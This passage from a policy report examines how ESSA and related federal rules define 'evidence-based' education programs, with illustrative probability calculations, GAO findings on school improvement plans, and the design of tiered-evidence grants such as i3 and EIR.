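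| Point | What Works Clearinghouse, Version 5.0 | Evidence for ESSA, Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the program | No minimum | 10 weeks in most subjects |
| Single-case studies | Can earn the top research rating | Not accepted |
| Largest gap in attrition | 10.9 points, and less when overall loss is high | 15 points |
| Several outcomes in one area | Averaged, then tested once | One significant benefit is enough |
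| Benefit in only one grade or district | Normally part of the full-sample average | Can be enough |
| Whole schools assigned, but pupils analyzed individually | Significance recalculated | Recalculated for strong and moderate, but not for promising |

The differences mostly make it easier for a program to get a rating. The rule on grades is new in 2026. If a trial analyzes five grades separately, each with at least 350 pupils in at least two schools, a significant gain in one grade can earn a strong rating unless a significant harm overrides it. A program with no effect has about a 12 percent chance of producing at least one such gain by luck. Evidence for ESSA publishes the average effect across all eligible studies, including unfavorable ones, so a careful reader would notice that the benefit was small, but a district official who looks only for the word "strong" would miss this.

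The rule in the last row of the table is riskier. Pupils in the same school resemble one another, so 1,000 pupils in 20 schools provide much less information than 1,000 pupils chosen separately. Suppose a trial assigns 20 schools by lottery, tests 50 pupils in each, and a tenth of the variation in scores lies between schools. An analysis that ignores which school each pupil attends will find a significant benefit from a program with no effect about 21 percent of the time, instead of 2.5 percent. Evidence for ESSA acknowledges that this method overstates significance and says that promising ratings are only preliminary. But a promising rating is enough to qualify a program for school improvement money under ESSA.

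Version 3 also changed how the site treats quasi-experimental studies. Under the previous rules (Evidence for ESSA, 2026), a study that matched its groups after the fact could be rated no higher than promising. Now it can be rated moderate if its researchers defined both groups from everyone with starting data, so that a reviewer can see who was lost from the study. If they kept only pupils with complete results, it can still be rated no higher than promising. A good argument for the change is that a careful study of old school records need not be worse than one planned in advance. The argument against it is that a researcher who already has the final scores can try several comparison groups and report the most flattering one. The new standards forbid using outcomes to form the groups, but a reviewer with only the finished report will find it hard to tell whether the researcher complied.

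Evidence for ESSA has a category that ESSA itself lacks, for programs whose qualifying studies found no significant benefit.

### One reading program under four rules

A hypothetical tutoring program for struggling readers is tested in two well-run trials, with several teachers in each group. The first trial uses a lottery to divide 200 pupils in one school evenly between tutoring and a control group. The tutored pupils gain 0.30 standard deviations more than the control group, a statistically significant difference. The second trial assigns 1,000 pupils in ten other schools the same way and finds a gain of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

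Under the U.S. Code, the program qualifies as having strong evidence because of the first trial. The second trial does not change that rating, and a district can pay for the program with school improvement money.

Under 34 CFR 77.1, the program has promising evidence. The first trial took place at one site and is too small for the higher tiers. Its sample can't be combined with the second trial's, because the regulation allows that only if each study found a significant benefit. The second trial doesn't lower the rating, because it found no effect rather than harm. Evidence for ESSA would also rate the program promising, since its standards don't count null results as negative.

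The program probably fails under a clause like the one in Family First, which requires the "overall weight of evidence" to support a program's benefits. The Clearinghouse combines studies by giving more weight to more precise results, so the second trial counts five times as much as the first. The combined gain is about 0.07, with a margin of error of about 0.11 in either direction, which the Clearinghouse would call "uncertain effects". But Family First's clause does not prescribe a method, and an official who counted trials instead would find one success and one failure.

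Suppose the second, larger trial had found a gain of 0.10 instead of 0.02. That result isn't significant on its own either, but combined with the first trial it gives an average gain of about 0.13, which is significant. The 1,200 pupils attended 11 schools, so a Clearinghouse report on the program would rate the evidence strong, and an applicant could cite that rating in a grant competition. Without such a report, the two trials would still count only as promising.

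ESSA ignores nonsignificant trials, so it accepts some programs that probably don't work, but treating every such trial as a failure would reject some that probably do. Combining the results of all the trials avoids both errors, although it takes skill and time. The Education Department's 2023 guidance suggests that districts ask what "most studies" of a program find, including null results, but they do not have to.

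### What one significant result is worth

How much confidence one favorable trial deserves depends on how many programs work. Suppose 10 of 100 programs work, and each of the 100 goes through one trial that measures one outcome. The trials detect 30 percent of the programs that work, which is roughly what a 200-pupil trial can do when the true gain is 0.20 standard deviation and the researchers don't adjust for earlier scores. At the usual 5 percent significance level, each program that doesn't work has a 2.5 percent chance of a favorable significant result and the same chance of an unfavorable one.

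On average, 3 of the 10 working programs pass, along with 2.25 of the 90 that don't work. So only 57 percent of the programs that pass work, even though every trial was honest and well run.

If each program's trial measures five independent outcomes and one significant benefit is enough to pass, a useless program's chance of passing rises to 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 11.9 percent. About 10.7 useless programs would then pass, on average. If three working programs still pass, the share of passing programs that work falls to about 22 percent.

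Keeping that number at three is a harsh assumption, because a program that works may improve several outcomes and so also have several chances to pass. If working programs improved all five outcomes, and each improvement had a 30 percent chance of being detected, about 8.3 of them would pass, and the share would be 44 percent. Real outcomes also tend to move together, which reduces the number of programs that pass by chance. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

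| Assumptions | Working programs that pass | Useless programs that pass | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 work, 30 percent detected, one outcome | 3 | 2.25 | 57% |
| Five independent outcomes, working programs no likelier to pass | 3 | 10.7 | 22% |
| Five independent outcomes, working programs improve all five | 8.3 | 10.7 | 44% |
| 80 percent detected instead of 30 | 8 | 2.25 | 78% |
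| 30 of 100 work instead of 10 | 9 | 1.75 | 84% |
| Two significant trials required instead of one | 0.9 | 0.06 | 94% |

The first assumption, that 10 in 100 programs work, is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. The calculation also leaves out unpublished failures and researchers who search their data for a significant result, and accounting for either would lower the share.

Requiring two favorable trials nearly eliminates false positives, but if each trial has a 30 percent chance of detecting a program that works, the requirement also rejects nine of the ten programs that work. Larger trials are a better remedy. With 350 pupils instead of 200, the chance of detecting a gain of 0.20 rises from about 30 percent to 46 percent, and the share of passing programs that work rises to about 67 percent. The regulation's minimum size therefore helps modestly. Adjusting for pupils' earlier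 scores, as good researchers do, would improve the odds at either size.

Small trials with significant results also tend to overstate a program's effect. In a trial with 200 pupils and no adjustment, a gain has to reach about 0.28 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true gain is 0.20, every trial that meets that threshold overstates it, so a district that buys the program should expect a smaller gain than the trial reported.

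The same arithmetic applies to the invented reading program, which had a 57 percent chance of working after its first trial. A trial of 1,000 pupils would detect a true gain of 0.20 about 89 percent of the time, so the second trial's failure to find one lowers that chance to about 14 percent, but the program still has ESSA's top rating.

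## Spending school improvement money under the ESSA tiers

Buying a program with the improvement reserve comes late in a process that begins when the state lists schools for comprehensive support. The list includes the lowest-performing 5 percent of Title I schools, every public high school where a third or more of the students fail to graduate, and Title I schools where one group of students, such as English learners, has done very badly for years without enough improvement. For each school, the district must write a plan with the principal, teachers and parents.

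### From the list to an approved plan

The plan must start from a needs assessment. Under the Education Department's nonbinding guidance, the district finds the school's largest performance gaps, works out their causes, and looks for strategies that address those causes. One plan that GAO read for its 2024 review did this well. Students with disabilities had low reading scores, and the plan attributed the problem partly to teachers who did not understand how dyslexia affects reading, so it included training in reading interventions for those students. The district must also identify any "resource inequities", such as a shortage of experienced teachers compared with other schools.

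Next the district chooses its interventions. The guidance suggests asking how strong the evidence is, whether the studies involved similar students, and whether the school has the staff and money to run the program properly. The school, the district and the state must approve the plan, and the state then monitors how the district carries it out.

Getting the money requires a separate application. A state can divide its reserve by formula, by competition or both. For the 2020–21 school year, GAO put the average award at about $140,000, but state averages ranged from $13,000 to nearly $500,000. At least 14 states planned to hold competitions, according to Education Week's *Satisfying ESSA's Evidence-Based Requirement Proves Tricky* (2018). Results for America (2018) pointed out that stronger evidence would help a district win one. Under a formula, a district usually gets as much money for a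 program with promising evidence as for one with strong evidence.

The choice of program matters because the school has a set period, at most four years, to meet the state's criteria for leaving the list. If it doesn't, the state must take stronger action, which can mean replacing the school's leaders or closing it.

### Where a rationale is enough

The California Department of Education's *Evidence-Based Interventions Under the ESSA* tells districts that the ban on the fourth tier applies only to improvement money. But a listed school's plan must include evidence-based interventions even if the school receives no such money, and many schools receive none. In 2020–21, 42 states gave improvement money to schools on the comprehensive list, and the share of those schools that received it ranged from 23 to 100 percent by state. An unfunded school can satisfy the law with a good rationale for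 its program and some continuing effort to examine the program's effects.

Martin West argued in Education Next's *From Evidence-based Programs to an Evidence-based System* that Congress meant the fourth tier to increase the supply of tested programs, not to let a rationale justify a program permanently. He wanted the department to require that any evaluation paid for with federal money be good enough to reach the "promising" tier. That would have given programs a way out of the lowest tier, which the statute does not provide.

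### What GAO found in the plans

For its 2024 review, GAO randomly sampled 100 of the 5,112 schools on the states' comprehensive lists in 2019–20 and dropped 10 that did not belong in the sample. Two analysts independently read the latest available plan for each of the other 90, usually the one for 2021–22.

| What the plan contained | Estimated share of plans | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
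| At least one intervention | 86% | 77–92% |
| At least one intervention supported by a high-quality study that the What Works Clearinghouse had reviewed | 58% | 48–68% |
| An intervention that high-quality studies reviewed by the Clearinghouse had shown to be ineffective | 18% | 11–27% |
| A needs assessment, or a reference to one | 73% | 63–82% |
| A discussion of resource inequities, or a statement that someone had reviewed them | 52% | 42–63% |
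| An intervention, a needs assessment and resource inequities | 42% | 32–52% |

The 86 percent is the share of plans with any specific strategy that seemed to GAO to aim at better student outcomes, or at related ones such as teacher performance. The other 14 percent offered only general ideas, such as "data-based decision making". GAO did not test whether the strategies met the legal definition of evidence-based, because no complete list of qualifying programs exists. But it reported the figure under the heading of evidence-based interventions, and some later summaries wrongly give it as the share of plans with an evidence-based program.

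The 58 percent figure comes closer to answering the legal question, but it is probably too low, because the Clearinghouse has not reviewed every trial and doesn't review correlational studies, which are enough for the promising tier. The share of plans with at least one program in the top three tiers is probably between 58 and 86 percent, before allowing for sampling error, since a plan with no intervention can't contain an evidence-based one. Neither figure measures how much of the money went to such programs, because a plan with one well-studied program counts toward the 58 percent whatever else it contains.

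A plan can also be counted in both the 58 percent and the 18 percent. Because of ESSA's one-study rule, the 18 percent does not measure how many plans broke the law. GAO also found schools using programs for students the research did not cover. One school planned to give kindergartners a reading program that had proved effective only in higher grades. Department officials said that this is allowed and can be reasonable, especially if the school evaluates the results.

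### How schools choose, and who checks

GAO also interviewed seven leaders of listed schools and ten district officials. These groups were too small to represent the country, but none of the seven school leaders had heard of the What Works Clearinghouse. Two said they often asked colleagues for recommendations or posted in social media groups. Other officials turned to vendors or paid consultants. In GAO's 2019 survey, officials in 30 states rated the Clearinghouse moderately or very helpful. State officials seem to know more about the evidence than school leaders do.

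One reason is staffing. State and district leaders told the Center on Education Policy, a research group at George Washington University, that their staffs were "lean" and the evidence requirement was a "big lift," Phi Delta Kappan reported. In GAO's survey, 34 states found it moderately or very challenging to help schools select evidence-based interventions.

State approval is supposed to catch weak choices of intervention, but a state may record those choices loosely. The Kentucky Department of Education's *School Improvement Funds (ESSA Section 1003)* lists improvement awards with a column for the "evidence-based intervention." The entries include "Student Motivation" at one elementary school and "Curriculum Alignment" at another. These may be shorthand for specific programs, but the entries alone don't give enough detail to find a study.

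The Education Department reviewed nine states between 2020 and 2023 and found that one did not require school improvement plans to include evidence-based interventions. Its staff read sample plans but did not judge whether the programs in them met the legal definition of "evidence-based," which they considered outside the department's role. The states and districts under review chose which plans to submit. After the Government Accountability Office (GAO) objected, the department agreed to pick the plans itself from spring 2024.

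### One district's purchases

Hollands, Chang and Holmes (2021), in *What Does It Mean to Call a Program 'Evidence-Based' Anyway?*, examined what one large Southern school system bought with its Title I money over three years, at the district office and four sampled schools. They first checked whether each program had at least one favorable study that would fit ESSA's top three tiers and involved students of about the same age. Programs that passed accounted for 70 percent of the spending. When they instead judged each program on all the relevant studies they could find in four research databases, the share fell to 50 percent.

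For 20 percent of the money, a single study supported the program but the wider research did not. That is two-sevenths of all the spending that met the one-study test. The work appears to be the same research that the journal *Educational Policy* published in 2024 and that America Forward cites against the one-study rule. It covers all Title I spending, not only the improvement reserve, so most of the purchases that failed the one-study test probably broke no rule.

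The researchers were trained in this kind of review and still needed a year to finish it, so a principal could hardly do one before each purchase. Good evidence from elsewhere also doesn't guarantee local success. Hollands and colleagues described a district where Reading Recovery, a well-researched tutoring program for struggling young readers, was not producing gains overall. Officials kept the program and checked whether the schools with the most struggling readers had their fair share of trained teachers.

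More recent research also points to weak use of evidence in districts. In *Capacity for Change*, McCauley and Meyers (2026) studied how three large urban districts used federal money and research to help underperforming schools, and found critical gaps in all three.

### Whether schools leave the list

GAO's March 2026 report found that, of the 5,464 schools on the comprehensive list in 2019–20 that were still operating three years later, 46 percent had left the list. The share ranged from 93 percent in Vermont to 1 percent in Ohio, which requires a school to meet its exit criteria two years in a row. The gap probably reflects differences in state rules more than differences in teaching. A school can also leave the bottom 5 percent just because others have fallen below it.

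GAO's statistical model linked exit to characteristics such as poverty, size and location. A 5 percent rise in the share of students in poverty reduced a school's odds of exit by 12 percent. The model did not include which programs a school used or how well researchers had tested them.

Educators at 25 state agencies, districts and schools commonly named six strategies for getting off the list:

- winning staff support for a clear mission
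- changing the school's culture and expectations
- getting teachers to work together
- using data to adjust teaching
- targeting teacher training
- sustaining the gains

The six strategies do not include choosing a well-tested program, although a school could use research to pursue several of them. The interviews cannot show that these strategies caused the improvement, because GAO did not check whether schools that left the list used them more often than schools that stayed on it.

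In an August 2025 letter published by the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats, Representative Bobby Scott of Virginia, the committee's senior Democrat, asked GAO to study the evidence rules directly. He wanted to know how the rules affect the choices of states and districts, what obstacles they face, and how the department could help. He cited GAO's earlier finding about social media groups. The March 2026 report does not answer these questions. GAO began that audit in October 2024, before Scott's request, and did not examine the evidence tiers.

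### Does the requirement change anything?

Eloise Pasachoff's 2017 *Columbia Law Review* essay *Two Cheers for Evidence* argued that ESSA's evidence rules barely limit anyone. The law mentions evidence dozens of times but requires it in only two places, both in Title I. One is a district's plan for involving parents, where the fourth tier is enough and districts face little consequence for falling short. The other is the school improvement plan, which affects a small share of schools. Elsewhere, the law mostly encourages evidence, or requires it only if a state decides it is "reasonably available".

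Pasachoff thought that even where the rule applies, the definition was so generous that districts could find support for a vast range of programs. That leaves room for the cherry-picking Johannes Bos warned of. A 2016 regulation would have made this harder by barring a district from choosing a program with lower-tier evidence when one with higher-tier evidence was also appropriate, but Congress repealed it in March 2017.

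Pasachoff's deeper objection is that many disputes about schools concern goals, which research can't settle. In 2017 the White House budget director defended a plan to end federal funding for after-school programs by saying there was no evidence they raised achievement. She suspected that the real disagreement was over what government should do and what it should leave to families. Two members of Congress who defended the programs appealed to children's safety and the needs of working parents. A study showing that school vouchers lower math scores will not persuade someone who judges vouchers by whether parents are satisfied. Pasachoff did not oppose the evidence rules, but she worried that officials would present choices about values as neutral findings.

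One argument for even a lenient standard is that it changes what districts ask for and what companies offer. After interviewing officials in five districts, Diane Stark Rentner of the Center on Education Policy told EdWeek Market Brief that vendors who want a part in school improvement "have to have evidence for their strategies" (*Finding 'Evidence'-Backed ESSA Strategies a Challenge for Districts, Report Finds*). Baltimore City Public Schools encourages vendors to document their results and tells them that schools can use federal funds to buy only evidence-based interventions. That is broader than what ESSA requires, so a rule for a small part of Title I has influenced purchases well beyond it. Pressure on vendors makes sense because SRI's *Leveraging Evidence to Procure Educational Products That Work* (2026) found that contact with a product through vendors or peers played a role in purchases,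 especially of supplemental materials.

Greater demand for evidence will not necessarily lead to better choices. Pasachoff noted that companies may produce only the minimum evidence needed to make a sale. Education Next's *What Works vs. What We Can Evaluate* warned that school leaders may feel pressure to choose approaches that are easy to evaluate over those that matter most to teaching. For example, a software package is much easier to test in a trial than the effect of a better principal.

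GAO's figures support Pasachoff's view of the rule's reach. Few public schools are on the comprehensive list, and most schools are outside the rule even though it also covers schools listed for the poor results of particular groups of students. But the lists include many of the schools where a bad choice does the most harm, and the comprehensive list alone covered about 2.5 million students in 2019–20.

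The figures also support her view that the rule is a weak constraint, but for two different reasons. The 14 percent of plans with no specific intervention did not meet even a generous definition, so the problem there is inadequate checking. The 18 percent with a program that good studies had found ineffective may often have been legal, so at least part of that problem comes from the definition.

The 58 percent figure doesn't show whether the reply is right. Popular programs attract researchers, so many plans would have included a well-studied program even without a rule, and GAO had no comparable sample from before ESSA. Some plans did discuss the strength of the evidence and its relevance to their own students, as one would expect if the reply were right, but GAO did not estimate how many. The seven school leaders who had never heard of the Clearinghouse are evidence against the reply, although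 district staff or vendors may have done the searching for them.

GAO's data can't test the argument about values, but the plans contain an example of it. Whether a struggling school should get more money or better teachers than a school across town is partly a question of fairness. No trial of a tutoring program can answer that question, so a plan can cite a good study without addressing it. Only about 13 percent of plans appeared to examine whether funding was fairly distributed (the confidence interval is 7 to 22 percent).

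A stronger test of the reply would compare what schools buy just inside and just outside the bottom 5 percent, since these schools are otherwise much alike. If the rule changes choices, the listed schools should buy more programs with good evidence than the schools just outside. The comparison would require records linking purchases to evidence tiers, and researchers are only beginning to find out whether they can assemble them. The William T. Grant Foundation, which says little is known about how much weight districts give to evidence, is funding a pilot that will try to trace 25 district requests for elementary reading materials from 2024–25 to the products the districts bought, and assign each product a tier.

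## Awarding grants by strength of evidence

Tiered-evidence grants offer more money to programs backed by stronger research, whereas the school improvement money a district receives by formula usually doesn't increase with the evidence for its program. The fullest example is the Investing in Innovation Fund (i3), which the Education Department ran from 2010 to 2016 and later studied in detail. In *Federal Efforts Towards Investing in Innovation in Education Through the i3 Fund*, Goodson, McCormick and colleagues (2024) counted 172 grants, worth about $1.4 billion, to school districts, universities and nonprofits.

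### How i3 ran its competitions

The department initially set three tiers of grants. Development grants, the lowest tier, paid grantees to build and test new ideas in a few places. Validation grants helped programs with some good evidence reach new regions or new kinds of students. Scale-up grants, the highest tier, helped well-tested programs expand nationwide.

Applicants for the two upper tiers had to submit studies that met criteria GAO reproduced from the 2015 competition in its 2016 report. The criteria resembled those in 34 CFR 77.1, the department's general rule for competitive grants, but were looser in two ways. For "strong" evidence, two large, multi-site studies that met Clearinghouse standards with reservations could replace one that met them without reservations. For "moderate" evidence, a study that met the standards without reservations could be small or limited to one site.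 At either level, a significant and overriding negative effect on the same outcome ruled out the claim, even if it came from another study the Clearinghouse had reviewed.

The tier then set the size of the award. The department made 115 Development grants, 46 Validation grants and 11 Scale-up grants. The two upper tiers accounted for a third of the grants and $1.04 billion, almost three-quarters of the money. Their grants averaged about $18 million, compared with about $3.4 million for Development grants.

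Clearinghouse staff then checked the studies that applicants cited, and panels of outside experts scored the proposals, with evaluation specialists scoring the evaluation plans. A proposal also had to serve high-need students and fit one of the topics the department had chosen for that year.

Every grantee had to pay for an independent evaluation. The department expected Validation and Scale-up evaluations to meet Clearinghouse standards, but only encouraged Development grantees to meet them. In 2015 it began giving extra points to Development applicants who proposed a rigorous evaluation. It also spent $25 million over the life of the program, or about $145,000 per grant, on experts who coached the evaluators. The experts and evaluators typically spoke nine times a year. All but one of the evaluators registered their study designs in advance, which makes it harder to hide unfavorable results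 or search the data for favorable ones. Of 21 Development grantees whose proposed designs could not have met the standards, 14 switched to designs that could. The department never tested whether the coaching caused these improvements.

A grantee with good results could apply to the next tier. Goodson and colleagues found that 38 percent (about 13 of 34) of the Development and Validation grantees whose programs improved student outcomes went on to win a higher-tier grant from i3 or its successor.

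### What paying in stages saves

The argument for tiers is that testing a program costs less than expanding it, so an agency should test many programs and expand only the ones that pass. The savings depend on the quality of the tests.

Suppose again that 10 of 100 untested programs work, and that awards match i3's averages. Giving all 100 an upper-tier grant would cost about $1.83 billion, or $183 million for each program that works. Suppose instead that the agency gives each one a Development grant and expands only those with a favorable trial. If the trials detect 30 percent of the programs that work, about five programs pass, and three of those work. The total is about $430 million, or $144 million for each working program expanded, and seven programs that work are not expanded. If the trials detect 80 percent, eight working programs pass, and the cost falls to about $65 million for each.

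The 10 in 100 is a guess, and the calculation ignores any benefit to the students a Development grant serves. Still, it suggests that weak evaluations in the lowest tier remove much of the advantage of having tiers, and i3 required the least rigorous evaluations from grantees in that tier.

### Education Innovation and Research

ESSA replaced i3 with a similar program, Education Innovation and Research (EIR). The tiers became Early-phase, Mid-phase and Expansion, and state education agencies could now apply. In December 2023 the U.S. Department of Education made 45 awards worth $277 million (Stanford, 2023, *Here's How the Feds Are Spending $277M for Academic Recovery*). Two years later it announced 24 awards worth $256 million. The average award rose from about $6 million to nearly $11 million, largely because the department held no Early-phase competition for fiscal year 2025.

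The 2025 rules appeared in September. The Mid-phase notice in the Federal Register (2025) capped awards at $10 million over five years, with 8 to 15 expected. The U.S. Department of Education's *Applications for New Awards; Education Innovation and Research (EIR) Program Expansion Grants* (2025) capped top-tier awards at $15 million, with 4 to 8 expected. The two competitions shared an estimated $253 million, which the department could also use for strong applicants it had turned down the year before.

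Every proposal had to concern literacy, which excluded programs in math, science and other subjects, although the law describes EIR as a fund for ideas that come from the field. However, Goodson and colleagues suggested that narrower competitions might teach the department more. They had looked for features that successful i3 programs shared and found none, perhaps because the programs differed in so many ways at once.

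Reviewers scored proposals out of 100:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Plan for expanding the program | 35 |
| Quality of the planned evaluation | 30 |
| Project design | 20 |
| How innovative the approach is | 15 |
| Bonus: a state agency or tribe runs the project | up to 10 |
| Bonus: the project expands tutoring or similar help | up to 5 |

None of the four main criteria covers the strength of a program's past results. Applicants need prior evidence to qualify, but after that a program with six good trials competes on equal terms with a program that has one. The bonus for state agencies is worth 10 points, compared with 15 for planning an evaluation that could earn the Clearinghouse's top research rating. State agencies won 10 of the 24 awards, up from a historical average of fewer than one per competition. The bonus seems to have helped, and the department credited the new priority.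 More state agencies may also have applied once they knew about the bonus.

The entry test became easier too. The 2025 notices took their definition of "evidence-based" from ESSA instead of the stricter regulation, 34 CFR 77.1. A Mid-phase applicant needed one good quasi-experimental study with a significant benefit, and an Expansion applicant needed one good experiment. Unlike the i3 rules, the definitions have no minimum sample, no requirement for more than one site and no clause about harmful effects. The hypothetical reading program with one small favorable trial and one large failed one has only promising evidence under the regulation, but appears to qualify for an Expansion grant of up to $15 million.

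The department also changed who verifies an applicant's evidence. Under the notices, either its own staff or outside reviewers with statistical training can do this, with the help of existing Clearinghouse ratings. Staff losses may be part of the reason. Sawchuk and Lieberman (2026), in *After Months of Standstill, Ed. Dept. Announces New Federal Research Funding*, reported that in early 2025 the administration fired staff and cut contracts at the Institute of Education Sciences, which runs the Clearinghouse.

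EIR was still funding new projects in late 2026. In November, Ohio announced a $10 million grant to coach more than 350 middle school teachers in teaching reading through science and social studies, according to Newsroom America's *Ohio Wins $10 Million Federal Grant to Boost Middle School Literacy* (2026). The state will use a method that University of Texas researchers developed. Frank's *Notre Dame's Early Learning Foundations Lab expands literacy work to Nebraska* describes a five-year grant of nearly $10 million for two programs that help adults read with preschool children.

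Competitive grants overall are less settled. Lieberman (2026), in *Trump's Ed. Dept. Is Still Disrupting Grants*, found that the Education Department had slowed its abrupt cancellations but was using procedures that led to fewer new grants and less stability for recipients. The preference for states has also spread beyond EIR. In a release reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Fiscal Year 2026 in Review*, the department said that nearly 80 percent of its new elementary and secondary grants in fiscal year 2026 went to state agencies or projects that states had endorsed. The office that runs EIR sent nearly $500 million of its funds through the Labor Department and the Department of Health and Human Services that year.

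### Setting a share of spending instead

An agency can hold a competition only for money it can refuse to give. Congress can instead require each recipient of a formula grant to spend a minimum share on programs in the higher tiers. The Social Security Act sets such shares for home visiting, Family First and reemployment services. Congress sets the share for the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program, which awards competitive grants, in its annual spending laws.

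| Program | Share | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Home visiting | At least 75 percent on evidence-based models, and up to 25 percent on promising new ones | In force; Congress last renewed the program in 2022, through fiscal year 2027 |
| Teen Pregnancy Prevention | 75 percent to repeat proven programs, 25 percent to develop and test others | In the fiscal year 2016 law, and repeated through at least fiscal year 2024 |
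| Family First | At least half of a state's federally reimbursed spending on "well-supported" services | Full rule in effect since fiscal year 2024 |
| Reemployment services | 25 percent on programs with high or moderate ratings in fiscal years 2023 and 2024, 40 percent in 2025 and 2026, 50 percent after that | At 50 percent since October 1, 2026 |
| Social Innovation Fund | No fixed share | No new money since fiscal year 2016 |

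i3 had no fixed split, but its upper tiers ended up with 73 percent of the money, close to the 75 percent that Congress chose for teen pregnancy and home visiting. The agencies differed more in when they checked the evidence. The Department of Health and Human Services reviewed the research before it invited applications and published a list, which by July 2016 had 44 teen pregnancy programs and 17 home visiting models. Applicants for the larger share picked from the list. This spares a small organization from having to find and defend studies, and the agency reviews each program once instead of once per applicant. But a program that isn't on the list yet has to compete for the smaller share, whatever its merits.

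A fixed share can also be too high for the number of tested programs available. Family First required half of the spending to go to well-supported services from the start, when few services had that rating. Congress suspended the rule for fiscal years 2020 and 2021, and for the next two years it let services from the middle tier count as well. Well-supported services are still a small minority. The reemployment law avoids the problem by setting a low share at first and raising it on a published schedule, which gives states and researchers time to test what states already do. It also lets states spend up to 10 percent of their grants on evaluation. This seems the better model for a field with little research, provided Congress keeps to the schedule.

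The Social Innovation Fund, run by the Corporation for National and Community Service, a federal agency that supports volunteering, gave money to grantmaking organizations. These organizations chose local nonprofits and judged their evidence using the agency's guidance, and the agency confirmed the choices before the nonprofits received any money. Local nonprofits therefore applied to a nearby funder instead of entering a federal competition. The lowest evidence tier required only a reasonable hypothesis supported by some credible research.

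### The difficulties GAO found

GAO's 2016 report covered i3, home visiting, Teen Pregnancy Prevention, the Social Innovation Fund and the Labor Department's Workforce Innovation Fund, which together awarded about $4.1 billion from 2010 to 2015. GAO interviewed officials from all five programs, as well as 18 grantees from three of the programs in three metropolitan areas. The grantees were not a representative sample, and the report includes little from organizations that applied and lost or never applied.

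Some of the trouble concerned fidelity, or how closely a grantee follows a program's original design. A program that is changed too much may not produce the original results, but grantees often had good reasons to make changes. One teen pregnancy grantee using a curriculum from the 1990s corrected outdated information about HIV, rewrote scenarios to include more kinds of students, added basic material for younger ones, and moved the classes from weekends to the school day. The department required grantees to get such changes approved, a process some found slow. It also assigned some of its officers to follow a single program across all the grantees using it, and published a summary of the changes it had allowed. Grantees had to collect reports from independent observers on 5 to 10 percent of sessions.

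Grantees pay program owners a fee and need their consent to adapt the material, so an owner who wants repeat customers has a reason to approve almost any change. For home visiting, the department began approving changes itself, in addition to the owner.

All 18 grantees had trouble with evaluation. Some had never worked with an independent evaluator, and state and local governments found it hard to hire one in the time the grant allowed. A trial needs about twice as many people as the program will serve, and participants must accept that they may get nothing new. One job-training grantee feared a public backlash over turning people away and planned to advertise the program as a lottery. The Labor Department hired a firm to coach its grantees, published a 74-page guide, and gave them up to 11 months after the award to finalize an evaluation plan.

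Events outside a grantee's control could also disrupt a study. California skipped its standardized tests one year, which affected the outcome data for an i3 evaluation, and the Education Department worked with the grantee to keep the study's methods sound. Evaluations of job programs depended on state wage records, which some states would not share and which arrive two or three quarters late. Grants usually last three to five years, so the last groups to finish a program often had no wage data by the time the grant ended. In 2013 the Education Department changed its rules so that it could extend grants for data collection. One 2010 i3 grantee received four more years to see whether its students finished high school.

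The agencies also had trouble finding enough qualified reviewers, because few reviewers could judge a research design and three of the five programs ran a separate competition for each tier at the same time. The Education Department recruited reviewers through academic journals and scheduled i3 reviews at different times from its other grant reviews. Officials also said that grant officers had to learn to coach grantees as well as check their compliance. Three of the four agencies used cooperative agreements, a form of grant that lets the agency be more involved in the work.

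Officials worried that legislators might see a study that found no effect as a reason to end the whole program, even if it pointed to something a grantee could fix. GAO recommended that the White House budget office set up a formal way for agencies to share what they had learned. Staff there thought informal meetings and an existing web portal were enough, but officials from three of the programs said they did not use the portal for this purpose.

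Only two of the five programs, both at the Department of Health and Human Services, continued under the same name. i3 became EIR, the Workforce Innovation Fund's authorization expired in 2015, and Congress stopped funding the Social Innovation Fund.

### What the design costs

The agencies differed on how much of a grant should go to evaluation. The Labor Department required at least 15 percent in its latest round, while the teen pregnancy program expected its 2015 strong-evidence grantees to spend no more than 10 percent. i3 set no figure. Some grantees resented spending any grant money on evaluation because they wanted it to reach the people they served.

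Setting an evaluation budget as a percentage of the grant works poorly, because a good trial needs about as many schools under a small grant as under a large one. Fifteen percent of an average i3 Development grant is about $500,000, and 15 percent of an average upper-tier grant is about $2.7 million, yet by the Institute of Education Sciences' rule of thumb, a trial under either grant needs 50 to 60 schools to detect a modest effect. A large grant can easily fund a trial of that size. UIC Today's *UIC researchers awarded $10M grant to boost young learners' reading skills* describes an EIR project that will train teachers in 80 Illinois schools and compare them with 80 schools that go without. A Development grantee working in a handful of schools cannot run a similar trial. An agency that wants reliable answers from its lowest tier would have to give fewer, larger grants or pay for the evaluations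 separately.

**Small applicants.** Applicants often need an evaluator's help to write a competitive proposal before they have any grant money to pay for it. Grantees who already knew an evaluator told GAO that this made applying easier. Agencies offered webinars and written guides, but they generally could not coach individual applicants closely because that would be unfair to the others.

The 2025 EIR competitions added to the burden. The Mid-phase notice gave applicants 32 days to apply. They also had to contribute 10 percent of the grant amount, or up to $1 million, in cash or in kind, unless the department waived the requirement. The department pointed out that 18 of the 24 winners were new to EIR, but new winners are not necessarily small, and many were state agencies.

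It may be right to keep small organizations out of the upper tiers. *Tiered Evidence Grants* (Patrick Lester, 2017), a study for the IBM Center for The Business of Government, found that the large national organizations with i3 Scale-up grants did better than school districts that acted largely on their own. A small organization with a good idea would normally start in the bottom tier. Lester thought that even there i3 had produced few, if any, groundbreaking ideas, and he wanted national experts to help choose the projects. In 2025 the department skipped the Early-phase competition, which closed that tier to new applicants.

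In seven years, i3 made only 11 grants in its top tier, Scale-up. The first four with published results went to KIPP, a charter school network; Teach for America, which recruits new graduates to teach; Success for All, a reading program for whole schools; and Ohio State University, for Reading Recovery. All four programs were well established before i3 existed.

By 2016, GAO found, few of the hundreds of grantees across all five programs had moved up a tier, including only two i3 grantees. Three home visiting models and seven teen pregnancy programs had moved from their department's lower tier to its upper one. Roughly 13 i3 grantees eventually moved up, about 9 percent of the lower-tier grantees whose evaluations Goodson and colleagues reviewed. The tiers are meant partly to screen out ineffective programs, and most new ideas fail. Some grantees also moved down on purpose. One with a training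 program for reading teachers went back to the lowest tier to test an online version, which budget office staff regarded as a success for the tiered model.

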